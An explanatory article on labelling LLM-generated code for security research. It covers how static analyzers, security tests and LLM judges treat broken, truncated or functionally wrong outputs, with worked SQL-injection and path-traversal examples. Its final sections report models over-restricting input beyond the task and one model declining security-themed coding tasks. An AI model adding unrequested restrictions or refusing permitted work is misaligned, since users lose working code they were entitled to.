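# How to label broken and functionally wrong model-written code for security

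## Security labels for model-written code and the outputs they do not fit

A security label is a mark, usually "secure" or "insecure", that a researcher gives to a program written by a large language model such as GPT or Gemini. Developers put a growing amount of this code into real products, and some of it has flaws that an attacker can exploit. To measure how much of it is flawed, researchers give a model a list of programming tasks, run tools on the resulting programs, and turn the findings into one label per program.

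That procedure assumes that each reply contains a program worth judging, but many do not. A model may decline the task, stop mid-line, leave out a bracket, or write code that runs but gives the wrong answer. A *broken output* is any generation that does not do the task, whatever the reason. A *working output* is code that passes the tests for the requested behaviour.

### What the labels are for

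The older use of security labels is to measure how often models write insecure code. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 security-sensitive scenarios and found roughly 40% of the resulting programs vulnerable, as Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy recount in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of measurement on 32 models and 380,800 programs. For the newest flagship models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs did the task but failed a security test. Google's flagship went from 69% working programs to 94% over three generations, but its share of working but insecure programs barely changed.

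The newer use is the study of what goes on inside the model. While a model reads or writes text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or a piece of one). These may contain information about a program's security that is missing from the model's answers. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, on pairs of Python functions from real projects, one vulnerable and one with the flaw fixed. When asked for a written verdict, the models gave the same answer for both functions in 72–97% of cases. A small classifier using the activations ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61–67% of cases, against 50% for guessing. It did only slightly better than the best way of prompting the same model, and the difference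 was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

### From prompt to score

Researchers first choose a weakness to look for, usually from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list of types of software weakness. MITRE, an American non-profit, created the list in 2006, and it has grown to nearly 1,000 software entries. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* distinguishes CWE numbers, which identify types of flaw, from CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in particular products. The example here is CWE-89, SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to communicate with databases. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes a program that builds an SQL command from outside text without neutralising the special characters in that text. The database may then treat part of the text as a command.

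The *prompt* describes a task in which the flaw is easy to introduce. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 such tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs. The descriptions omit words like "safe" to test what a model does for a user who is not thinking about security. A prompt that tests for SQL injection might be "Write a Python function `find_user(conn, name)` that returns every row of the table `users` with that name."

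The model generates a *program* from the prompt, token by token and usually with some randomness, so one prompt can yield many different programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task. The test harness (the researchers' scripts and the machines they run on) sends the prompt, extracts the code from the reply and passes it to the tools.

Three kinds of tool supply the *verdict*:

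- A **static analyzer** looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. Bandit's *B608* is a rule of this kind for Python. It reports a string that resembles an SQL statement if the program assembles the string from pieces, as in `"SELECT ... " + name`. Its confidence is low by default and rises to medium if the string goes straight into a call that executes it.
- A **functional test** checks whether the code does what the prompt requested. For `find_user`, it could put a user called Ann into a small database, look her up and compare the result with her row.
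- A **security test** runs the code on a crafted input and checks whether one particular weakness shows. Here it could pass the name `x' OR 'a'='a` and check whether other people's rows come back. For other weaknesses Peng and colleagues watch the running time or invalid memory access.

A *labelling rule* then turns verdicts into a *label*. For example, "insecure if the security test fails, otherwise secure" is a labelling rule, but it is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to label a program on which the test cannot run. Sternfeld and colleagues use a stricter target for their main results, counting an output as positive only if it passes both the functional and the security test. The share of all outputs that pass both is the *joint rate*.

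A measurement study ends there, with a percentage, but a study of activations needs three more steps. Researchers first *record activations* at a chosen layer and token. Sternfeld and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, to find out whether the outcome is already predictable at that point. Researchers then train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, with weights 2 and −1, the activations 0.5 and 0.2 give a score of 0.8. Real probes have thousands of weights, and training adjusts them until the two classes get different scores. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes training such a probe at every block of the network and keeping the one with the smallest error.

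The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose "insecure" is the positive class, two insecure programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two secure programs score 0.6 and 0.1. The insecure program scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Sternfeld and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.780 for SQL injection and 0.584 for weak DSA keys, a cryptographic flaw, on outputs held out from training. The mean was about 0.70 for each model.

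The question of how to label a model's failed attempts arises once the labels describe code the model itself has just written. It did not arise for Wiryadi, who trained on a fixed collection of functions from before and after a security fix.

### Where outputs break

*Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (2025) describes a rough order of errors in generated code, from syntax errors through run-time failures to wrong behaviour. Adding replies that contain no code to the start of this order gives seven kinds of broken output. Each kind has a corresponding harness fault that looks the same in the logs.

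| Kind of broken output | What the model did | Harness fault that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or empty reply | Declined, or wrote nothing | The script failed to find the code in the reply |
| Comment-only reply | Described the code without writing it | The script kept the wrong part of the reply |
| Cut off at the token limit | Rambled or repeated itself until the limit | The limit was too low for the task |
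| Syntax error | Left out a bracket | The language version was too old for valid code |
| Missing dependency or build failure | Imported a library that does not exist | The library exists, but nobody installed it |
| Crash at run time | Read past the end of a list | The test database was absent |
| Wrong behaviour | Returned the wrong rows | The test itself was wrong |

The last of the seven, code that runs but fails the functional tests, is *functionally wrong output*. An *unanalysable output* is one on which a given tool cannot produce a verdict. An output can be unanalysable for one tool but not for another, because a missing library stops a test but does not necessarily stop an analyzer that only reads the text.

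Some categories of broken code overlap. A program cut off by the token limit usually has a syntax error too, but *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) separates incomplete code from syntax violations because the causes differ. The category can also depend on the programming language. An undeclared variable stops a C program from compiling, but in Python it causes an error only at run time. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Pato Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) excludes interpreted languages for this reason.

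How often each kind occurs depends on the language and the model. Syntax errors are rare in Python, where *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) puts them below 2.44%. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reviews seven older models and attributes less than 10% of all errors to syntax, including missing imports. It finds that misread requirements and faulty logic make up the largest group. The pattern differs in compiled languages. Pato Nogueira and colleagues collected 52,669 programs that failed to compile and 34,057 that failed at run time, from seven mostly small models. Rust, whose compiler is unusually strict, accounted for 44% of the compile failures. Undeclared variables and missing imports appeared in every model's code.

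The strongest current models write less broken code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fails the functional tests on only about 6% of its programs. But a probe needs access to a model's activations, which rules out closed models, and researchers tend to choose smaller open models because recording their activations takes fewer resources. The three models that Sternfeld and colleagues probed did much worse on the unaltered prompts of the same benchmark. CodeLlama 70B passed the functional tests on 15.0% of the C tasks and 76.0% of the Python tasks, and even the best of the three, Qwen3-Coder 30B, failed on 38% of the C tasks. When a probe is trained on such outputs, a large share of its labels depends on how researchers treat broken code.

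### Faults of the model and faults of the harness

A failure caused by the harness is not evidence about the model, so the harness should be repaired and the program run again. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to do this with the benchmark of Peng and colleagues. Its limit of 2,048 tokens per reply was too low for reasoning models, which use tokens to work through the problem before they answer. A capable model could have run out of tokens before it reached the code and appeared incompetent. Santos de Moura's team raised the limit to 65,536 for most of the models they ran and also corrected three tests.

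CyberSecEval, an earlier security benchmark, includes 1,916 code samples marked as vulnerable. According to Peng and colleagues, the benchmark's own static analyzer flagged only 562 of them because the samples were incomplete snippets with syntax errors and missing dependencies.

Extracting code from replies is another weak point. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic code, treats the entire reply as code if its script cannot find a program in it. This keeps badly formatted programs in the data, but the benchmark also analyzes refusals as if they were programs.

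It takes some judgement to tell the model's errors from the harness's. A `match` statement is valid in Python 3.10 but a syntax error in Python 3.8, so a failure under 3.8 is the harness's error unless the prompt specified that version. An import of an uninstalled library is harder to assign. If the prompt lists the permitted imports, as the prompts of Peng and colleagues do, the model has failed to follow it. If the prompt has no such list, the researcher should install the library. Evaluation errors like these may have little effect on a ranking of models, but they can affect a probe, which learns from individual verdicts. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that relies on automated execution and a language model as judge, reports that its evaluation errors affect individual verdicts but don't change the ranking of models.

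### One function in four versions

Suppose the harness is in order, and four samples come back for the `find_user` prompt. The working version is this:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The missing-bracket version differs by one character, at the very end:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
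    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchall(
```

The cut-off version stops before the query:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    """Return every row of users with this name."""
    query =
```

And the do-nothing version returns nothing:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    return None
```

The working version is insecure by any definition. It returns the right rows for ordinary names, so it passes the functional test. But if the name is `x' OR 'a'='a`, the query's condition becomes `name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`, which is true for every row, and the caller receives the whole table. The fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name separately, as Python's *sqlite3* documentation and GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the page for the corresponding rule in the CodeQL analyzer, both recommend.

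The missing-bracket version contains the same flawed line, but Python can't run it, so nobody can attack it. If a developer added the bracket, the flaw would become exploitable. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that flaws often come down to a few tokens, such as the C function `gets` in place of the safer `fgets`. The cut-off version ends before the tokens that would have made it either safe or vulnerable. If it had been cut off one line earlier, it would have been valid Python, a function with only a docstring, and would have behaved exactly like the do-nothing version. The do-nothing version runs, contains no SQL and cannot leak any rows. Peng and colleagues call such an answer a no-op and regard it as secure but useless.

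Which of the four versions are insecure depends on what the word means. If it means that the text contains the flawed line, the working and missing-bracket versions are insecure. If it means that an attacker could exploit the program as it stands, only the working version is. A researcher who wants to know what the model tends to write would count the missing-bracket version as a sign that it tends to write flawed code, but would learn nothing about SQL injection from the cut-off one. All three readings are reasonable, and a labelling rule has to use one. It also has to specify whether the remaining versions count as secure, count as insecure, form their own class or are dropped from the data. A study has to make these choices and work out how they affect the security rate it reports and the AUC of its probe.

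## What static analyzers do with code that does not parse or build

Researchers have to turn a static analyzer's list of findings into a label. An empty list is harder to interpret than one with findings, because the analyzer returns an empty list both when it checks a program and finds nothing and when it cannot check the program.

### How an analyzer reaches a verdict

Most analyzers work in three steps. They first *parse* the file, turning its text into a tree that records which expression belongs to which statement. In the working version of `find_user`, the tree contains an assignment to `query` and, beneath it, the pieces of text that the program joins. The analyzer then builds a *model* of the program, which records which function each call refers to and where each value can travel, though simple analyzers do little of this. Finally, the analyzer compares the tree or the model with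 its *rules*, each of which describes one weakness, and writes a finding for every match.

Analysis of broken code can fail during parsing or modelling. A missing bracket stops a strict parser, so no rule runs on the file. A call to a missing library parses, but the analyzer may have no model of what the call does, and a rule that depends on the call then finds nothing. Functionally wrong code goes through all three steps like working code, and the analyzer cannot detect that it returns the wrong rows.

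The simplest labelling script ignores all this:

```python
label = "insecure" if findings else "secure"
```

This line marks a program as secure both when the analyzer checked it and found nothing and when the analyzer failed to parse it. To tell the two cases apart, a script has to read something besides the findings, such as the analyzer's log, its list of errors or its *exit code*, a number that a command returns when it finishes.

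### CodeQL with and without a build

GitHub's *Creating CodeQL databases* explains that CodeQL uses an *extractor* for each language to build a database from a program's source code, then runs queries on the database to find weaknesses. For Python, JavaScript and Ruby, the extractor reads the source files directly. For compiled languages, CodeQL originally had to observe a build. GitHub's *CodeQL build options and steps for compiled languages* explains that a tracer intercepts the build and passes information to the extractor. Code that the build leaves out does not enter the database, so if a C program fails to compile, the queries have nothing to search.

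GitHub has since dropped this requirement for several languages, starting with Java and C# (GitHub, *CodeQL code scanning can analyze Java and C# codebases*, 2024). C and C++ followed with a preview in June 2025 (GitHub, *CodeQL can be enabled at scale on C/C++ repositories in public preview*, 2025) and a full release that October. Go, Kotlin and Swift still need a build, according to the build modes listed in GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages*.

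Without a build, CodeQL infers the compiler settings and the location of header files from the code. GitHub warns that the results can be less accurate if a C program relies on custom macros or many external libraries. For Java, CodeQL queries the build tools Maven or Gradle for the libraries the program needs, guesses from package names if that fails, and may analyse some files only partially. The C/C++ preview covered more than 10,000 repositories and had a success rate of over 70% without manual intervention, according to GitHub's *CodeQL scanning Rust and C/C++ without builds is now generally available* (2025). Most of those repositories presumably hold code that can be built, so the figure is a poor guide to how well build-free analysis works on generated fragments.

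Since version 2.21.4, the CodeQL command line has had an option to analyse C and C++ without building the code. A broken C program may be partly analysed with that option and missing from the database without it, so "We used CodeQL" is an incomplete description of a method.

CodeQL reports its failures separately from its findings. For interpreted languages, it prints whether extraction succeeded for each file. For compiled languages, it prints only the build output. GitHub's *Exit codes* lists code 32 for when the extractor found no code to analyse, and code 33 for when at least one query timed out. After a time-out, CodeQL may have checked the program for only some weaknesses.

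An exit code applies to the whole command, so its usefulness to a researcher depends on how the harness groups the programs. The command fails if a program has its own database and leaves it empty, but if 500 programs share a database, the command can succeed even though several of them are missing. GitHub's documentation for *database create* also describes an option that replaces the failure on an empty database with a warning. This keeps a long batch job running but removes the clearest sign that CodeQL analysed nothing. A harness can also create an empty database from valid code if it supplies a build command for a Python program, because this stops the normal extractor from running.

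CodeQL also writes extraction errors to a log. GitHub's *Extraction errors in the database* says that most such errors have little effect on the analysis and that a small number is normal. That is reasonable for a project with thousands of files, but a generated program is often a single file, so one extraction error may affect everything the model wrote.

### Bandit, Semgrep and text patterns

Bandit parses each file with Python's own parser and skips the whole file if it contains a syntax error. It lists skipped files separately, with the reason, so a script that reads only the findings gets the same empty list for a skipped file as for a clean one. Because the parser comes from the Python version Bandit runs on, Bandit on an older version also skips valid files that use newer syntax.

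Semgrep, an analyzer whose rules look like fragments of code, is more tolerant. When it cannot parse part of a file, it can skip that part and apply its rules to the rest. It then records a partial parsing error next to the findings. A file can therefore be partly analysed, and an empty list of findings is uninformative if the flawed line is in the part Semgrep skipped.

Some detectors need no parser because they search the text for a pattern, usually written as a *regular expression*, a compact notation for describing strings. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) describes CodeShield, which combines regular expressions with Semgrep and has 23 rules for C and C++. CodeShield is part of Meta's Purple Llama project, which also produced CyberSecEval. When code has a syntax error, a regular expression in a mixed detector like this still matches the flawed line, but a Semgrep rule may not,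 so the detector can find one weakness and miss another in the same file.

A regular expression either matches or does not, so it has no separate result for a failed analysis. It also matches text regardless of its purpose. If a model declines a task and quotes a line of vulnerable code as a warning, the expression can still match that line.

| Tool | What happens to a file with a syntax error | Where the failure shows |
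|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on Python | Extraction of the file fails | Console and log |
| CodeQL with a build | The file is missing from the database | Build output, and the exit code if the database is empty |
| CodeQL without a build | CodeQL may analyse part of the file | Extraction log |
| Semgrep | Semgrep analyses part of the file or none of it | List of errors |
| Bandit | Bandit skips the file | List of skipped files |
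| Regular expression | The search covers it like any other text | Nowhere |

### The four versions on paper

The four versions of `find_user` show how these differences affect the labels. The text pattern is `"SELECT .*" *\+`, which matches a quoted string that begins with SELECT and is followed by a plus sign. CodeQL's rule for SQL injection looks for user-controlled data, and the bare function does not show where `name` comes from, so for CodeQL we assume that each version sits in a file with a small web application that opens the database and takes the name from a request.

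| Version | Bandit | CodeQL | Text pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Finding, low confidence | Finding | Match |
| Missing bracket | File skipped | Extraction error, no finding | Match |
| Cut off | File skipped | Extraction error, no finding | No match |
| Do-nothing | Analysed, no finding | Analysed, no finding | No match |

With the one-line script, Bandit and CodeQL label the working version insecure and the other three secure. The text pattern labels both the working version and the missing-bracket version insecure. Bandit and CodeQL never applied a rule to the line in the missing-bracket version, so their result does not contradict the text pattern's on whether the line is dangerous. Semgrep could label that version either way, depending on whether its parser recovers the assignment above the missing bracket.

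Of the three versions that Bandit and CodeQL label "secure", they analyzed only the do-nothing version. A harness could distinguish it from the other two by reading the skipped files or the extraction errors. The text pattern gives identical results for the cut-off and do-nothing versions, so its output can't be used to tell them apart. Filters can also hide findings. Bandit's finding on the working version has low confidence because the program stores the query in a variable before executing it, so a harness that discards low-confidence findings would label all four versions secure.

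### How many programs the analyzers lose

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) recorded how many generated programs CodeQL could analyse. They were testing whether removing a phrase from a prompt makes the resulting code less secure. From 150 prompts, they made 4,320 variants for each of C, Java and Python, each missing one phrase or clause. Three open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Athene-V2 72B and Phi-4 14.7B) then wrote 40,230 programs in total.

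The harness did a lot to make these programs analysable. It removed explanations around the code, read the import statements and installed the libraries that were publicly available. It built the Java programs with Maven and compiled the C programs with suitable settings. CodeQL still could not analyse all of them. These are the counts for the altered prompts, with the three models added together:

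| Language | Programs | Analysed | Not analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12,960 | 12,960 (100%) | 0 |
| C | 12,960 | 12,783 (98.63%) | 177 (1.37%) |
| Java | 12,960 | 11,251 (86.81%) | 1,709 (13.19%) |

The paper's text gives 86.81% as the failure rate for Java, but the counts in its results table show that this is the success rate. CodeQL failed on about one Java program in eight. The failure rate was 9.0% for Qwen's programs, 12.3% for Athene's and 18.3% for Phi-4's.

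The vulnerability rates in the paper are percentages of the programs CodeQL could analyse, so a program it could not analyse counts as neither secure nor insecure. This hardly matters for large differences, but some comparisons rest on very few programs. For example, Phi-4's Java code appears slightly riskier with the original prompts (9.17%) than with the altered ones (8.44%). The first figure comes from 11 vulnerable programs among the 120 analysed, and CodeQL failed to analyse another 30. The difference between the two rates amounts to about one program.

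Shahid and colleagues used a different denominator, dividing the number of vulnerable files by the number of all generated files. They wrote 84 prompts based on weaknesses in C and C++ and gave them to ten models, once with a plain system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and once with one that stressed security. CodeQL needed each program to compile, and several did not because of syntax errors, unsupported libraries or code for another platform. A file that failed to compile could not add to the vulnerable count but still added to the total, so it affected the rate in the same way as a secure program.

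With the security prompt, Llama2-7B wrote code for only 62 of the 84 tasks. It declined 17 of the other 22 on security grounds, and for the remaining five it described the steps or asked for more details. The total of generated files excludes these 22 replies, so the formula leaves out replies without code even though it treats another kind of broken output as secure.

CodeQL found a weakness in 3 of Llama2's 62 files, or 5%, the lowest rate in the study, and Shahid and colleagues describe the model as more secure than the rest of its family. But Llama2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and CodeLlama had the most files that did not compile. If, for example, 20 of Llama2's 62 files had failed to compile, the rate among the files that CodeQL analysed would be 3 in 42, or 7%.

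Llama2 did worse under a second analyzer, Snyk Code, which found seven types of weakness in the code it wrote with the plain prompt, more than for any other model. CodeQL may have missed weaknesses in files that never compiled, or the two analyzers may look for different things. Gemini's results support the second explanation. Its code also often failed to compile, yet CodeQL found weaknesses in 34% of the files from the plain prompt, the highest rate for that prompt, while Snyk Code found none. The paper's totals are not enough to show which explanation is right; that would require comparing the two analyzers on the files that did compile.

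### Why the losses are uneven

The losses depend on the language, which makes them more harmful than random losses would be. A misspelled variable stops a Java build, but CodeQL still analyses a Python file with the same mistake. The 100% success rate for Python therefore reflects CodeQL's looser requirements for Python files than for Java ones, and does not mean that all the Python programs worked. Many broken Python outputs stay in the data and receive a label, while many similar Java outputs are lost before labelling.

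This difference also affects comparisons between languages. Cicalese and colleagues report average vulnerability rates of about 41% for Python, 9% for Java and 0.8% for C. The missing programs are too few to explain the gap between Python and Java. Even if all 1,709 missing Java programs were vulnerable, Java's rate for the altered prompts would rise to only 21%, against 43% for Python. Missing programs might explain a smaller gap. Cicalese and colleagues attribute the differences to program complexity and to what CodeQL can detect in each language, not to the languages' inherent security.

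Losses also depend on the weakness being tested, because some weaknesses are provoked by tasks that are more likely to need external libraries. Copying text into a buffer needs little beyond C's standard library, but encryption and web requests usually need an external library, and the build fails if that library is missing or the model has invented it.

Running an analyzer on the wrong platform can remove a weakness from the data almost entirely. The prompts of Shahid and colleagues include tasks for CWE-781 and CWE-782, which concern requests from ordinary programs to device drivers. CWE-781 is specific to Windows, but the researchers ran CodeQL on Ubuntu Linux, where a correct Windows driver does not compile because the Windows header files are absent. GitHub recommends running CodeQL's extraction on the platform for which the code was written. On another platform, a model's correct answers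 to such a task fail to compile along with its broken ones, and a count of findings makes the model look safe from that weakness.

When an analyzer can only partly analyse code, it is more likely to miss injection flaws than calls to dangerous functions. To find SQL injection, CodeQL has to follow a value from where it enters the program to the query, and it may fail if it cannot identify a function along the way. It can find a call to the dangerous C function `gets` without following any values, because the call itself is the flaw. The mix of weaknesses found in partly analysed code therefore reflects the analyzer as well as the model.

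### What a language-model judge does with broken code

Some benchmarks use a language model instead of an analyzer to look for weaknesses. The model does not depend on a parser, so it can still identify a flawed line when a bracket is missing. It can also predict how an unfinished program would have continued. How it treats broken code depends largely on its instructions.

*CIPHER* uses GPT-4o to judge cryptographic code in Python. The judge receives numbered lines of code and a list of 58 vulnerability types. It has to cite the lines that support each finding, and the scoring script discards findings without this evidence. The judge runs several times on each program, and the majority decides. In an audit of 210 judged programs, its accuracy against experts was about 86% for the sample as a whole.

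Two of the judge's instructions can conflict when a program is incomplete. The judge must not assume that missing code is correct, and must report missing authentication, the cryptographic step that detects tampering with an encrypted message. But it must also answer "unknown", or leave out findings, when it has too little evidence. If a model reaches its token limit after the encryption step but before the authentication step, the program is vulnerable under the first instruction and its status is unknown under the second.

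Refusals add to the problem, because the script's fallback passes them to the judge as code. The judge has instructions to consider only what would execute, so it should report nothing for a plain refusal. But *CIPHER*'s main score is the share of replies with at least one vulnerability, with no category for "unknown", so a refusal without findings lowers that share exactly as a secure program does. If the refusal includes a short example of what not to do, the judge may report the example, and the refusal then counts as vulnerable.

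## What functional and security tests do with broken code

A test harness has to record a pass or a fail even for a program that does not build or start. On a security test, whether such a program looks secure or insecure depends on how the researcher wrote the check.

### Two ways to write the same security test

Path traversal (CWE-22) makes a convenient example. A zip archive stores a name for each file, and the name may contain `../`, which means "one folder up". A program that trusts these names can write files outside the folder the user chose, perhaps over a configuration file. Suppose the prompt is "Write a Python function `unpack(archive, folder)` for zip archives without subfolders. Extract every file into `folder` and return True. If any file would land outside `folder`, write nothing and return False." This is a correct answer:

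```python
import os, zipfile

def unpack(archive, folder):
    root = os.path.realpath(folder)
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive) as z:
        paths = {n: os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, n))
                 for n in z.namelist()}
        if any(os.path.commonpath([root, p]) != root for p in paths.values()):
            return False
        for n, p in paths.items():
            with open(p, "wb") as f:
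                f.write(z.read(n))
    return True
```

An unsafe answer is the same function without the `if any` line and the `return False` below it. A third answer contains only `return False`. The fourth is the correct function, but the file first imports a library that does not exist, so Python stops before reaching the function.

The functional test unpacks an archive with two ordinary files and compares their contents. The security test uses an archive whose only file has the name `../evil.txt`. There are two natural ways to check the outcome:

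```python
# Check 1: did the attack fail?
secure = not os.path.exists(outside)

# Check 2: did the program respond as specified?
secure = result is False and not os.path.exists(outside)
```

Here `outside` is the place where `evil.txt` would land, and `result` is what the function returned, or `None` if it never returned anything.

| Answer | Functional test | Check 1 | Check 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
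| Correct | Pass | Secure | Secure |
| Unsafe | Pass | Insecure | Insecure |
| Always returns False | Fail | Secure | Secure |
| Does not import | Fail | Secure | Insecure |

The two checks agree on both working answers but disagree on the one that does not import, so a researcher who tries them only on working code will not notice that they differ. The answer that does not import passes check 1 because no file appears outside the folder, but it fails check 2 because the function never returned False. Neither label depends on the code below the import, so the unsafe function with the same faulty import would get the same two labels.

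The answer that always returns False passes both checks because the prompt requires the function to return False for a hostile archive. Only the functional test catches it. Check 2 could catch it too if the prompt instead required the function to skip hostile files and extract the rest. The test archive could then contain one hostile file and one safe file, and a function that extracts nothing would fail.

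Check 1 can also pass unsafe code by luck. If the hostile name is `../config/evil.txt` and the test machine has no `config` folder there, the unsafe function crashes when it tries to open the file, so the attack fails. The same attack would succeed on a machine that has the folder.

### When a crash or a delay is the attack

For some weaknesses, a crash or a time-out is the sign of a successful attack, so broken code tends to look insecure even under a check of the first kind.

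*SeCodePLT* (2024), a benchmark with more than 5,900 samples in Python, C/C++ and Java, contains a task of this sort for CWE-1333, which covers regular expressions that take extremely long on certain inputs. The function must split a string such as `some_text(other_text)` into the parts outside and inside the parentheses, and return `None` if the string lacks that form. The attack is a very long string of parentheses. The vulnerable reference program runs until it times out, while the fixed one returns `None`.

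A function with an ordinary endless loop fails this test and looks vulnerable, while a function that always returns `None` passes it and looks secure, even though there may be no regular expression in either. Both fail the functional tests because they cannot split the ordinary string.

For its C and C++ tasks, *SeCodePLT* puts the model's function into a real project, recompiles the project and runs an input that crashes the vulnerable version. If an unrelated mistake makes the new function crash on that input, the result looks like the original flaw unless someone compares where the two crashes occurred.

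### How three benchmarks combine the two kinds of test

The best-known benchmarks that run both kinds of test differ in how much they record about the programs that fail the functional ones.

According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, Peng and colleagues' benchmark CWEval records functional and security verdicts separately, so a program can be marked as working but insecure, or as secure but not working. The main score counts only programs that pass both, but the separate verdicts are still available as labels.

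*SeCodePLT* sorts each output into one of three classes: incorrect, correct but not secure, and correct. An output is incorrect if it does not compile, hits a run-time error, or fails any functional test. The paper reports no security verdict for incorrect code, so this class mixes harmless programs with dangerous ones. For the two strongest models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, the incorrect class included more than half of the C/C++ outputs and about 40% of the Java outputs.

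*BaxBench* (2025) consists of 392 tasks, which pair 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Each task is to write a complete backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. The harness starts each application, sends it ordinary requests as functional tests, and attacks it with *exploits*, requests designed to expose a weakness. For example, it sends a calculator service a sum to work out, then a piece of code to execute, then a power so large that computing it would exhaust the server. In a scenario that involves unpacking zip files, the harness tests for path traversal.

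The main score in *BaxBench* counts applications that pass every functional test and resist every exploit, and the paper calculates how common each weakness is among working applications only. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe the benchmark as attacking only applications that pass the functional tests, but *BaxBench* itself does not specify whether the harness also attacks failing applications, or how it handles time-outs and applications that never start. These omissions do not affect the main score, because an application that never starts cannot pass the functional tests.

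An exploit printed in the paper skips error responses and finishes with the message "test ok", much like check 1. To a researcher who used only the exploit results as labels, an application that answers every request with an error would look free of the weakness.

CWEval and SeCodePLT both validate their tests against known programs, but only against working ones. Each CWEval task has two working reference programs, one insecure and one secure. SeCodePLT requires that the vulnerable and fixed versions of each sample both pass the functional tests and that only the fixed version pass the security tests. This validation is good evidence that the tests can separate secure from insecure working code, but it doesn't show how they label broken code. Two security tests that agree on all the reference programs can still give the same broken program opposite labels.

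### What CWEval's security tests do in practice

Programs that do not build can fail CWEval's security test, although Santos de Moura and colleagues write that a program fails it only if it behaves insecurely under the attack. The results of Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, show this. Their system, SecGent, has a language model write code, runs the code against tests that the model wrote beforehand, and lets the model repair what fails. They used CWEval to judge each program before and after its repair.

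Among 291 repairs that SecGent kept, 58 turned a failed CWEval security test into a pass. In 48 of these cases, the program also began to pass the functional test, and 30 of those 48 programs had not built before the repair. CWEval had scored those 30 as both non-working and insecure. More than half of the apparent security improvements therefore came from programs that could not run before the repair and whose security had never been tested.

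The same paper's scores also show how CWEval labels broken outputs in general. For five samples on each of the 119 tasks, Al Mamun and Uddin report the shares of programs that pass the functional test, the security test and both. Subtracting the third share from the second gives the share of programs that pass the security test but fail the functional test. The table compares these programs with all broken outputs, for a plain prompt and for one that adds both an instruction to write secure code and five CWE descriptions selected by a relevance search.

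| Model | Broken, plain prompt | Of these, passed the security test | Broken, security prompt | Of these, passed the security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.1% | 8% | 28.7% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9% | 5% | 26.1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 29.6% | 10% | 32.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.5% | 14% | 34.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.3% | 0% | 10.4% | 24% |

With the plain prompt, CWEval's security tests failed at least 85% of each model's broken outputs. A script that reads only CodeQL's findings tends to pass broken code. The two methods can therefore give the same broken program opposite labels, so a comparison of their vulnerability rates would partly reflect this difference.

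In the most extreme case, all 91 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's broken programs also failed the security test. They were probably not all exploitable, since only about 4% of the model's working programs were insecure. It is more likely that many failed because they did not build, although the published scores do not separate the causes.

With the security prompt, the share of broken outputs that passed the security test rose for every model, to between 19% and 35%, even where the number of broken outputs hardly changed. Many of the broken programs that passed probably ran and blocked the attack but also rejected legitimate input.

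### Over-strict code

One CWEval task is to write a JavaScript function that stores values from a user in the headers of an HTTP response, the lines a web server sends before the page itself. The weakness is HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which an attacker uses a line break in a value to add their own headers. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave this task to Qwen3-Coder-30B with the plain prompt, all five samples stored the value without checking it. They passed the functional test and failed the security test.

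With the security prompt, the model wrote code that checked for line breaks but also restricted the language header to a single language code, such as `en-US`. Four of the five samples passed the security test but failed the functional one because they rejected lists such as `en-US,en;q=0.9`, which the task treats as valid. SecGent's version rejected only values with line breaks, and four of its five samples passed both tests.

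The over-strict function gets the same pair of verdicts as a function that does nothing, although only the over-strict one contains the correct defence, along with a restriction that nobody requested. A researcher who wants to know whether the model took the weakness into account needs more than the two verdicts to tell these functions apart.

The specification determines whether refusing to process input is a defence or a defect. In another task, a Python function has to list the contents of a directory that the user names. GPT-OSS-20B, given a prompt that an automatic optimizer had extended with worked examples, wrote one version that rejected every absolute path and others that allowed only directories inside the current directory. All five samples passed the security test, but only one passed the functional test. Such a limit is a defect here because the task doesn't call for it and the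 functional test uses a directory that it excludes, though many developers would welcome one on a public server.

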